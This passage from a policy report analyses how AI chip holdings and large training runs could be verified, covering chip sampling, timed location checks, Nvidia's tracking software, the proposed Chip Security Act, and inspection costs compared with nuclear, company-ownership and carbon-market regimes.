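About a third of the visits led to a report, a warning or a recommendation to revoke. Most of the violations concerned records. The ten most common types accounted for more than 152,000 violations, an average of 18 per inspection. The largest group, nearly 41,000, involved missing, late or wrong entries in the book where a dealer records guns coming in and going out. A dealer who sold guns illegally could hide the sales among ordinary bookkeeping errors.

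These shares may not hold for dealers as a whole, because the published figures combine random and targeted visits. If inspectors tend to pick shops they already suspect, the table understates how well the average dealer keeps records. An agency that wants to know how well holders comply has to inspect some of them at random and report those results separately.

The number of revocations is an even poorer guide, because it changes with policy. The Trace (2024) reported that ATF revoked three times as many licences in fiscal 2022 as in the year before, after the Biden administration adopted a zero-tolerance rule for wilful breaches of five serious gun laws. ATF had inspected a similar number of shops in both years. In May 2025, ATF announced a new national policy on what should follow from an inspection (ATF, 2025). The 83 recommendations in fiscal 2025 amount to about one for every 940 licensees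 other than collectors, so a dealer who considered only the risk of losing the licence would have little reason to fear inspections.

ATF also gets leads from gun traces, which don't depend on dealers' honesty or on random selection. It received 654,879 requests in the year to trace a gun by following its serial number from the maker to the shop that sold it. A shop that keeps turning up in traces is an obvious one to visit. Chips could provide similar leads, since the serial number of a chip found in a smuggler's warehouse identifies its first buyer. A few such finds might be more useful than hundreds of random visits.

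### Sampling chips instead of sites

All of these regimes choose which sites to inspect. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a DeepMind language model), Shavit (2023) proposed choosing chips instead, so that an agency could detect a forbidden training run without watching every data centre. Each chip would keep a record of its own work, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips.

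A large model is too big for one chip, so each chip in a cluster holds part of the weights in its memory during training. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of that part at random moments and store a short digital fingerprint of the copy where the owner could not alter it. The moments have to be random because otherwise the owner could swap in a harmless model just before each one.

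An inspector would pick a chip from a directory of owners and check its serial number, which also confirms that the owner has not sold it. The inspector would then read the chip's fingerprints and look for physical tampering. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to produce the records of the training run behind it, including the data and settings. Computers that both sides trusted would repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine, without showing the inspector any trade secrets. Chips could send in their fingerprints remotely, but an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections. Most such attacks leave visible damage, so somebody has to examine a few chips in person.

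Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run, and large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Training a model the size of GPT-3, released in 2020, would take about 121 H100s for a month. If the world had 10 million chips, about one in 82,000 would be involved, and inspectors would have to check about 200,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of picking one that was. A run 400 times as large would use 49,000 chips, or about one in 200, and 500 checks a month would give the same chance. These figures allow for the roughly 5% of chips in a month-long run that would have no record of it, since each chip saves a copy every ten days on average.

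The table gives Shavit's 2023 estimates for a world with 10 million H100s and a 90% chance of detection within a month. The last three runs were projections.

| Training run | Size (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Chips to check per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 121 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM, a Google model of 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 990 | 299,000 |
| Projected | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 77,200 |
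| Projected | 1.3 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 6,020 |
| Projected | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 million | 58 |

A developer cannot gain much by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more months in which to pick each chip. But a copy of the weights saved before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. The scheme can therefore be relied on to catch only runs of at least twice the permitted size.

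Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the work would take. Allowing for several more years of growth, he assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would then have to check 232,000 chips a year. If each checked 1,000 a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

At the end of 2025 the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, already two-thirds of the capacity he assumed. If every chip is treated as an H100, enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would by then have required about 154,000 checks a year. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24, which would raise the number to about 1.5 million. To catch a run at the treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 within a month, inspectors would have to check nearly half the chips in the world. The number of checks also grows with the stock, so a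 fixed limit becomes more expensive to enforce every year.

### What chip sampling would mean for small holders

Drawing chips at random would send most inspectors to the largest owners. With 154,000 checks a year, each chip would have a 0.77% chance of being selected. The five largest American companies would receive about 108,000 of the checks, many of them in the same buildings. An owner with 16 chips would have about a 12% chance of being checked in any year.

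Much of the inspectors' travel would still be to the smallest owners. In the earlier estimate, about 27,700 owners had between 16 and 100 chips each. Inspectors would need to check only about 7,500 of their chips, 5% of the total, but these would belong to about 6,300 different owners. Shavit suggests that owners could send selected chips to a neutral inspection site, which would also suit companies that do not want inspectors in their buildings. At the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even an owner with 16 chips would have a 72% chance of a check each year, so the agency would again have to deal with most small holders annually.

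Leaving out the small owners would save that work but could miss runs that pool their chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 390 H100s for a month, which eleven average owners from this group could supply if they could connect their chips well enough. Shavit considers this kind of collusion, particularly where a government makes several companies take part, and proposes treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. That works only if the directory also includes the small holders.

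The scheme had several unsolved problems in 2023. Researchers had not found a secure way to prove that training records were genuine, and others had already fooled the early methods. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the built-in software had no simple way to distinguish it from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that an owner had put under monitoring. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold could not keep the necessary records, and governments might not be able to find them.

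Some of the parts already existed. Nvidia had used chip software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt a shared design for the security component that checks a chip's software. The whole system is still a proposal, and no government is known to require AI chips to keep records of their training work. Companies have since bought millions more chips. Unless those can be updated to keep the records, an agency that adopted the scheme now would start with a much larger stock of chips that it could not sample.

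## Checking chips from a distance

An inspector needs nearly as long to reach a site with sixteen chips as one with a thousand, so the cost of visits rises with the number of holders. An automatic query over the internet costs almost nothing to repeat, and may be the only way an agency can check thousands of small holders.

The remote check closest to wide use is location verification, which estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signed query from a server at a known place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, suggested that regulators could use it to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), estimates that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million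 a year and that writing the chip software would cost less than $1 million.

If the 33,000 small owners in the earlier example paid the whole cost of the servers, each would pay between $76 and $380 a year. A day of an inspector's time costs more. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for a bill on tracking chips, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the average cost of a US export agency employee at $240,000 a year, or about $1,100 per working day before travel.

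### How a timed answer limits a chip's location

Modern AI chips contain a secret key, and each chip's key is different. The chip can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. A location check uses this ability in four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
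2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the answer took.
4. Software converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's signed answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and signing take time. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

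Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious agency would set the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply at 1,500 kilometres. Limits calculated this way are still precise enough for some places. Hainan, the southernmost province of China, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland, and a chip in a data centre elsewhere in peninsular Malaysia should easily reply in that time. Hanoi is harder, because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away. Ruling out China there would require a reply in less than a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be very close to the chip.

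One landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and several place it where their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this on a rented machine in a cloud data centre. The researchers compared the machine's response times with its true location and with 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true location but failed to reject two of the false ones. The agency must also know where each landmark really is. The researchers had to discard one of their 169 measuring points, which recorded an impossibly short delay, evidently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

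Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation would not work instead for verifying a chip's location, because GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A smuggler gains more by speeding up a chip's answers than by slowing them down, because slower answers only make the chip look farther away, which invites questions. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, because the private line is faster than typical, but not against a limit based on the speed of light. The limit is harder to cheat but less precise, so an agency has to choose between the two methods or use both. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible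 AI Development* (2025) describes network timing as insufficient by itself and recommends it as one check among several.

### What a location check misses

A chip can respond to a remote check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Much of the smuggling happens while chips are in warehouses or in containers at sea, where they cannot respond. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. A check would show nothing unusual during this process.

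If a register recorded each sale, the agency could set a date by which a new chip had to answer its first check and treat a missed date as a lead, though by then the shell company that bought the chip may no longer exist.

Chips can also go silent for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. If the 3.4 million H100-equivalents outside the largest owners were all H100s and failed at that rate, about 15,000 would go silent for good every year, or 42 a day. Among the 27,700 smallest owners in the earlier example, with 35 chips each on average, about 300 would lose two or more in a year through faults alone. A dishonest owner could pass off a few sold chips as failures.

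Other chips would not respond because owners such as hospitals and defence contractors may deliberately keep them off the internet. The agency would have to exempt those owners or visit them.

A location check also does not show what a chip is doing. A chip in Malaysia passes whether a local university is using it for weather forecasts or a Chinese company is renting it to train a model. It also passes if the registered owner has sold it to a nearby firm. Location verification can therefore show that chips have probably not left a region, but it cannot enforce the American limits on remote rentals or any treaty limit on training runs.

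The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart call this its main security problem, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They were considering cheating by governments with large budgets, and thought chips would probably need better protection against tampering. A reseller moving a few dozen chips has fewer resources than a government, but can work on the hardware undisturbed for as long as it likes. The landmarks need protection too, because an intruder who controls one can falsify its timings.

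### Video, visits and chips sent by post

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check that exported chips are where they should be, and they think all six could be ready in about a year. They based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on trials.

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | mostly | low | low |
| Visits | yes | high | high |
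| Video from fixed cameras | mostly | medium | moderate, during set-up |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | mostly | medium | moderate |
| Random requests to send in a chip | no | high | moderate |
| Timed location check | no | high | low |

The high rating for the timed check seems generous for a method that cannot detect chips in transit. It makes more sense for chips already in service, where the timed check and inspection visits are more closely matched than they look because each catches things the other misses. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector reading labels could have passed those servers, but they could not have answered a signed query because they had no key. However, a visit can find chips in a storeroom that no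 query would reach. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then have a powered-on chip prove its identity.

Video is cheaper than a visit because nobody travels, but an auditor still has to watch, so the work grows with the number of sites. The main worry is that an owner could replace the live picture with AI-generated video during the inspection. To make this harder, the auditor can ask staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can carry their own identity keys and stand within view of one another, so that one camera records any interference with the next. The IAEA uses purpose-built cameras in tamper-evident housings, but they are not on general sale. A company with three servers in a back room is unlikely to install such cameras, and a short live tour would suit it better.

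Random return requests may suit small holders best. The agency picks a serial number from the register and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, which checks it and returns it. The deadline is too short to retrieve a chip easily from another country. If an owner has secretly sold 5 of its 20 chips, a request for one chip has a 25% chance of exposing the sale, and requests for five different chips have about an 81% chance. The chips need no special software or network connection, so the method also covers owners who keep their machines offline.

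The embassies receiving the chips would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS would also need a register of chips by serial number, which it does not have. An owner with a single server might have to shut it down while a chip was away, although BIS could lend a replacement.

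Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods, with timed checks running continuously, video when something looks wrong, and visits for high-risk exports or unexplained gaps. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in a cost-benefit analysis, which found that timed checks are more cost-effective than inspections and work best alongside a small number of visits. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces the longer report that the analysis accompanies. The number of visits needed depends on how often honest owners' chips stop responding, which is unknown because nobody has run such a system across thousands of owners.

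### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had built a location check of this kind and had been demonstrating it privately. Customers would install it themselves, and it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. The company planned to offer it first on its newer Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support two older generations, Hopper and Ampere.

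The software is now generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presents it mainly as a maintenance tool. Owners install a small program on each machine, and it reports power use, temperature and faults to an online service. Once a day, or on request, it also has each chip send signed evidence that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. Nvidia says the program only reads data and cannot change the machine's settings, and has published the code so that customers can check this.

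The signed evidence works only on Blackwell and on Vera Rubin, the generation after it. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can report their condition but cannot prove their identity through the service. That leaves out most of the AI chips Nvidia sold in 2023 and 2024. As large companies replace those chips, many will probably reach small owners second-hand, so small owners may well hold a growing share of the chips that the system cannot identify. Hopper's hardware may not be the obstacle, as researchers have already demonstrated a basic location check on H100s.

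On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, so that the US Commerce Department can audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) links the change to pressure from Congress over reports that Nvidia had sold billions of dollars of chips to a Singapore company. The company was Megaspeed, where Nvidia's own count had found about 50,000 fewer processors than expected. Megaspeed says that it complies with export laws.

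The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if each had the computing power of two or three H100s, that would be little more than 1% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. The new duty will raise the number, but it applies only to companies that rent out chips. A university or manufacturer that buys a few servers for its own use does not have to install anything, and neither does anyone in the United States.

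Nvidia runs the servers used for the checks, and it has a commercial interest in selling chips. In October 2026 it told *MIT Technology Review* that the known diversion was insignificant compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of that capacity.

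### Objections from chip makers and from China

The chip industry has argued that compulsory tracking is not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review before any law. In March 2026 the association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical talks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account.

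Critics and supporters disagree partly about how much has to change. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major redesign of a chip takes two to three years. Supporters reply that the key is already inside the chip and the rest is software, which IAPS thought a company could deliver in as little as six months. Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence supports their argument for the newest chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, also objects to the demand that companies prove the technology at global scale before the law requires it, since nobody is likely to deploy it that widely without a requirement. But no one has published results from a large deployment in which owners were trying to cheat.

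Location checks also raise a security concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. Any software that answers messages from outside adds some risk, but a feature that only signs a number and returns it adds less than one that can change how the chip works. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill does not suggest compulsory remote shutdown. Those limits reduce the danger, but an ordinary programming error could still let attackers in.

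In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or shutdown switches. The industry fears that foreign buyers will believe the accusation and turn to Huawei, although Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's.

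Whatever its motive, the Chinese complaint matters for any treaty that included China. Beijing would be unlikely to accept response times measured by Nvidia's servers, and Washington would not rely on Huawei's. Each side would need landmark servers it trusted near the other's data centres, and chips from both countries' manufacturers would have to respond to them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting American AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 26 March 2026. Mondaq reports that the Senate then added its own version to the annual defence bill. By November the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*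 (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the last of the congressional negotiators agreed to include the act in the final defence package, with few changes. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. Both chambers still have to vote, and the final text was not yet public when the negotiators agreed.

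Earlier versions left the choice of method open. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular on-site audits, regular certificates from an American-headquartered company that controls the chips, and timed checks against a trusted landmark. An exporter might therefore comply through paperwork or visits, without any timed checks. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) begins with a government assessment of which mechanisms would work, so the Commerce Department would decide much of this after the law passed.

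No version described here lets the government switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a different form of that power next year. Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to confirm its licence before connecting. A smuggled chip that failed to check in would lose at least some of its use, but every honest owner would also depend on the licence server.

The act would reach some small holders because its requirement applies to the chip, whatever the size of its owner. The August 2025 text (House Rules Committee, 2025) would require every covered chip to have a location mechanism before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A clinic in Thailand that bought one new server with covered chips would therefore receive chips with the mechanism.

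The rule has large gaps, though. It would not apply to chips in the United States, where about 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up. It would not cover chips already abroad until somebody resold or moved them, and then the duty could fall on a used-equipment dealer or a small owner who had never heard of the act. The act's reporting duties fall on companies with export licences, and a small buyer who goes through a reseller usually has no licence. The act would also create no register of holders, so an agency could know that a chip was probably still in Thailand without knowing who had it.

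The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the House bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten extra staff to write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. Companies without licences would have to supply information on request. The office expects this to cost them less than $214 million a year, the level above which a federal requirement counts as a major burden on business.

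That figure does not include the cost of fitting chips with a location mechanism, because the law on such estimates does not count export licence conditions as requirements on business. The office expects the act to lead to penalties for very few additional people. The tasks it lists for the ten staff do not include visiting sites where chips have stopped responding.

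## Who does the work and what it costs

Timed location checks cost little to run, but an agency also needs people to process declarations, visit sites and find out why records and chips disagree. A simple formula gives a rough yearly bill:

cost = F + N × r + N × s × v + N × d × f

- F is the fixed cost of running the system, and N is the number of holders.
- r is what it costs each holder to report.
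- s is the share of holders that inspectors visit in a year, and v is the cost of a visit.
- d is the share of holders whose records don't match their chips, and f is the cost of settling one such case.

### Working through the formula

Suppose inspectors visit 20% of 5,000 holders each year at $20,000 a visit. The 1,000 visits would cost $20 million a year, which is $8 per chip if each holder has 500 chips and $250 per chip if each has 16. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the yearly inspection cost is about 0.03% of the price in the first case and 0.8% in the second. Over five years, inspections would add about 4% to the cost of the chips of a holder with 16.

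The other terms need more assumptions. The table uses a fixed cost of $10 million a year, including servers for location checks, and $500 a year per holder for reporting. The reporting figure is several times what American regulators estimated for small holders of radioactive sources, because chip owners have more repairs to report. The table also assumes that one holder in five has a discrepancy each year, and that an official needs three working days, at $1,100 a day, to settle it.

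| Yearly cost | 500 holders | 5,000 holders | 33,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reporting | $0.25 million | $2.5 million | $16.5 million |
| Visits to 20% of holders | $2 million | $20 million | $132 million |
| Settling discrepancies | $0.3 million | $3.3 million | $21.8 million |
| Total | $12.6 million | $35.8 million | $180.3 million |
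| Total per holder | $25,200 | $7,200 | $5,500 |

As the register grows, the cost per holder falls steeply at first, because more holders share the fixed cost, and then levels off. Each extra holder adds $5,160 a year at any size, and $4,000 of that is for visits. Better software can make reporting cheaper, but it does little to reduce travel costs.

The cost therefore depends mostly on whether the agency wants to detect widespread cheating or a single cheat. By the earlier sampling figures, the 60 random visits that would reveal widespread cheating among 5,000 holders would cost $1.2 million, and the 4,750 needed to find a single cheat would cost $95 million.

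### What inspectorates spend now

The $20,000 figure is an assumption, and the costs of two existing agencies give a rough check on it. The IAEA has budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of its operating budget (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Dividing that by the roughly 3,000 field checks it made in 2024 gives about €57,000 each. The verification budget also pays for work away from the sites, such as laboratory analysis and the evaluation of each country's records, so a visit alone costs less. But the €57,000 leaves out spending funded by voluntary contributions from member states.

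Nuclear inspections are also slow. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or between four and five days per check. heise online puts the number of inspectors at about 350, so each averaged around 40 days in the field and eight or nine checks that year. At that pace, 1,000 visits to chip holders would need about 117 inspectors. However, counting servers should take less time than measuring plutonium, and many chip holders have only one room to inspect.

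BIS, the US export agency, works much faster. Its officers made more than 1,400 checks on exported goods in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), a Democratic congresswoman's proposal to post more officers abroad. BIS had only 11 officers posted abroad in 2025. If 11 officers did all the 2024 checks, each made about 127, or one every two working days, while also dealing with foreign governments and companies. These checks cover every kind of controlled export, and many are probably much simpler than matching several hundred serial numbers.

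Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). That is about $408,000 per position. At that rate, an officer who made 127 checks a year would cost about $3,200 per check. The real figure is probably higher, because officers abroad probably cost more than the average and rely on analysts at home.

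A visit could therefore plausibly cost from a few thousand dollars to more than $50,000. At those prices, the 1,000 visits in the example would cost from about $3 million to more than $50 million, so a government would learn a lot from a trial with a few dozen small holders before setting a budget.

### Money or staff

The example's visits, at $20,000 each, come to $20 million, a sixth of what BIS spends on enforcement. At $408,000 per position, that would pay for 49 people, each making about 20 visits a year. A register of 33,000 holders would need 6,600 visits a year. At the same rate, those visits would take about 323 people, more than the whole enforcement unit has now. Settling discrepancies would take another 79 people full time.

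Money for the visits would be easier to find than staff, who take longer to add. The holders in the $132 million example have about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, worth over $100 billion at 2025 prices, so a small charge on each chip would cover the visits. GAO found that BIS grew from 403 to 585 funded positions over twelve years and had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016. The government has asked Congress for 370 more enforcement positions in fiscal 2027, about twice the whole bureau's growth over those twelve years. The request would raise the enforcement budget to $301 million and the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65.

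Kessler also said that enforcement staff already had "more cases and leads than they can handle". A register would produce more leads. If nobody follows them up, the extra reports will cost holders money without catching anyone, and dishonest holders will eventually notice. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* puts the bureau's current total funding at $235 million. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the full request, which would raise that total to $450 million, would not close the gap.

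Money may be the tighter limit for an international agency, because governments have to agree on its budget. The IAEA's member states fixed its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with nothing for inflation, although the agency expects nuclear power to grow quickly. Its management had proposed raising the budget with inflation, which would have provided €51 million more over two years. Members also pay late. According to *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), they still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had billed them for 2025. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* describes the 2027 budget as a cut in real terms that the agency could not sustain for long.

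In recent years the IAEA has reworked its inspection plans for 45 countries to concentrate on the quickest routes to a bomb. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says that the new plans had to fit within existing resources, and that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of these countries. A chip agency on a fixed budget would have to set similar priorities as the number of holders grew, and the smallest holders would probably lose their visits first.

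### The American register of company owners

The United States recently tried to register tens of millions of small organisations. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in January 2021 as part of a defence law, required most companies to report their "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control them. Criminals and sanctioned officials often hide money behind shell companies, which have a mailing address and little else, and few states ask who owns a company when it registers.

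The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ran the register. Its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) estimated that a first report would cost most companies $85.14. So many companies had to file that FinCEN's estimated total was $22.8 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year, with about 53 million hours of work a year, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2022). FinCEN concluded that the rule would have a significant economic effect on many small firms.

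Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week, reported that FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to file in the first year, at a cost of $21.7 billion for first reports. The average is just under $680 per company, eight times the cost for a typical company, so a minority with complicated ownership must account for most of the total. Costs would probably vary among chip holders in the same way. A university with two servers could fill in a form in an hour, but a neocloud that leases chips from an investment vehicle and rents them out through a partner might need a lawyer.

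The register opened in January 2024, and its legal status changed several times in the next fifteen months:

- In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled the law unconstitutional, but only for the members of a small-business association that had sued.
- In December 2024 a judge in Texas suspended the law for the whole country.
- In February 2025 the duty to report came back into force, with a deadline of 21 March.
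- On 21 March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies.

The exemption reduced the register from tens of millions of companies to a few thousand foreign ones, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*. Companies that filed on time had paid for a report the government no longer wanted, while those that ignored the law lost nothing. Small firms may therefore be less willing to comply the next time an agency asks them to report.

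GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2025) reports FinCEN's estimate that the exemption would save up to $13.6 billion in first-year costs and about $9 billion a year after that. The yearly saving exceeds the $5.6 billion that FinCEN had estimated as the total yearly cost three years earlier. FinCEN must have changed its assumptions or its way of averaging, so the estimates are uncertain. It did not estimate the value of the lost intelligence and said only that reports from American companies might be worth less than those from foreign ones.

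In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026) quotes the Treasury's admission that the original rule was "inadequately appreciative of business burden". The legal case against the register weakened when an appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling in December 2025 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. Three weeks later, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to bring the register back. They argue that the Treasury has in effect repealed an act of Congress by exempting 99.9% of the companies it covered, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026).

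A chip register would be far smaller. Even at $680 for each of 33,000 holders, reporting would cost about $22 million in total, a thousandth of FinCEN's first-year estimate. The holders would also be organisations that had spent at least half a million dollars on hardware, whereas many companies on the ownership register had hardly any assets. The American case is therefore a weak cost argument against registering chips. It is better evidence that a register has little political protection when millions of people bear the burden and few see a benefit.

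The narrowing also matters directly to a chip agency, because FinCEN's database would have shown who was behind American companies that split an order to stay below a registration threshold.

### Small emitters in Europe's carbon market

The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, has regulated small sites alongside very large ones for two decades. Power stations and factories must measure their emissions, have an independent verifier check the yearly report, and hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit. Before Britain left the system, the UK government commissioned a survey of what compliance cost British sites. Talbot (2016), in *Assessment of Costs to UK Participants of Compliance with Phase III*, analysed answers from 248 power and industrial sites, mostly about their costs in 2014. The figures cover administration only, not the price of allowances.

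| Size of site (tonnes of CO2 a year) | Average administrative cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | £0.03 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | £0.34 |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | £0.59 |
| Less than 25,000, full rules | £2.83 |
| Less than 25,000, simplified rules | £2.19 |

Among sites under the full rules, a tonne from the smallest cost 94 times as much to administer as a tonne from the largest. The gap is smaller in the chip example, where a holder with 16 chips pays about 31 times as much per chip as one with 500, but the chip holders also vary less in size than the sites.

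Small British sites and hospitals could choose a simplified scheme without compulsory verification. Excluding regulator fees, their yearly costs averaged £3,900, compared with £17,700 for sites under the full rules. Among small sites, the saving per tonne was much smaller, at about 23%, probably because the sites that chose the scheme were smaller to begin with. Sites in the scheme made up nearly a quarter of all sites and 10% of the administrative cost, but only 1% of the emissions. The regulator's yearly fee was £2,700 for sites in the scheme and £2,900 for the rest. The fee was about 40% of a small site's running costs and 14% of a larger one's.

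Costs also depended on how complicated a site's equipment was, and Talbot found large differences between sites with similar emissions. Half the cost of monitoring and reporting came from minor sources that together produced less than 2% of a site's emissions. A chip register could avoid much of this cost by ignoring low-powered or very old chips at sites already on the list. The agency would have to watch for owners who relabelled good chips as old ones, but timed checks or a few inspections could catch that.

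European governments have made limited use of their power to exempt small sites. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 8,704 sites in the EU emissions trading system in 2024, of which 4,872 emitted less than 25,000 tonnes. Fifteen countries had excluded another 621 sites, whose combined emissions were 0.3% of those from the sites that stayed in. Only about one in nine of the sites small enough to leave had left. A country that excludes a site must impose equivalent measures to cut its emissions, which reduces the saving. A site that grows past the limit must come back into the system, and four did so in 2024.

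A chip register could copy that last rule, but carbon is easier to track. A factory's emissions follow from the fuel it burns, and it buys fuel every year. Chips are bought once, so an exempt owner that grew past the threshold would appear in a seller's records once, if at all.

European rules for small airlines suggest a cheaper method than exemption. Air traffic controllers already record flights, so an operator that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year can have Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, generate its emissions report. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the operator can then submit the report with no further verification. Chip makers and server companies could fill in declarations from their sales records in the same way, and a small owner would only have to confirm or correct the list. This would reduce both work and typing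 errors. It would be least useful for owners who had bought second-hand, since the original seller's records would name somebody else.

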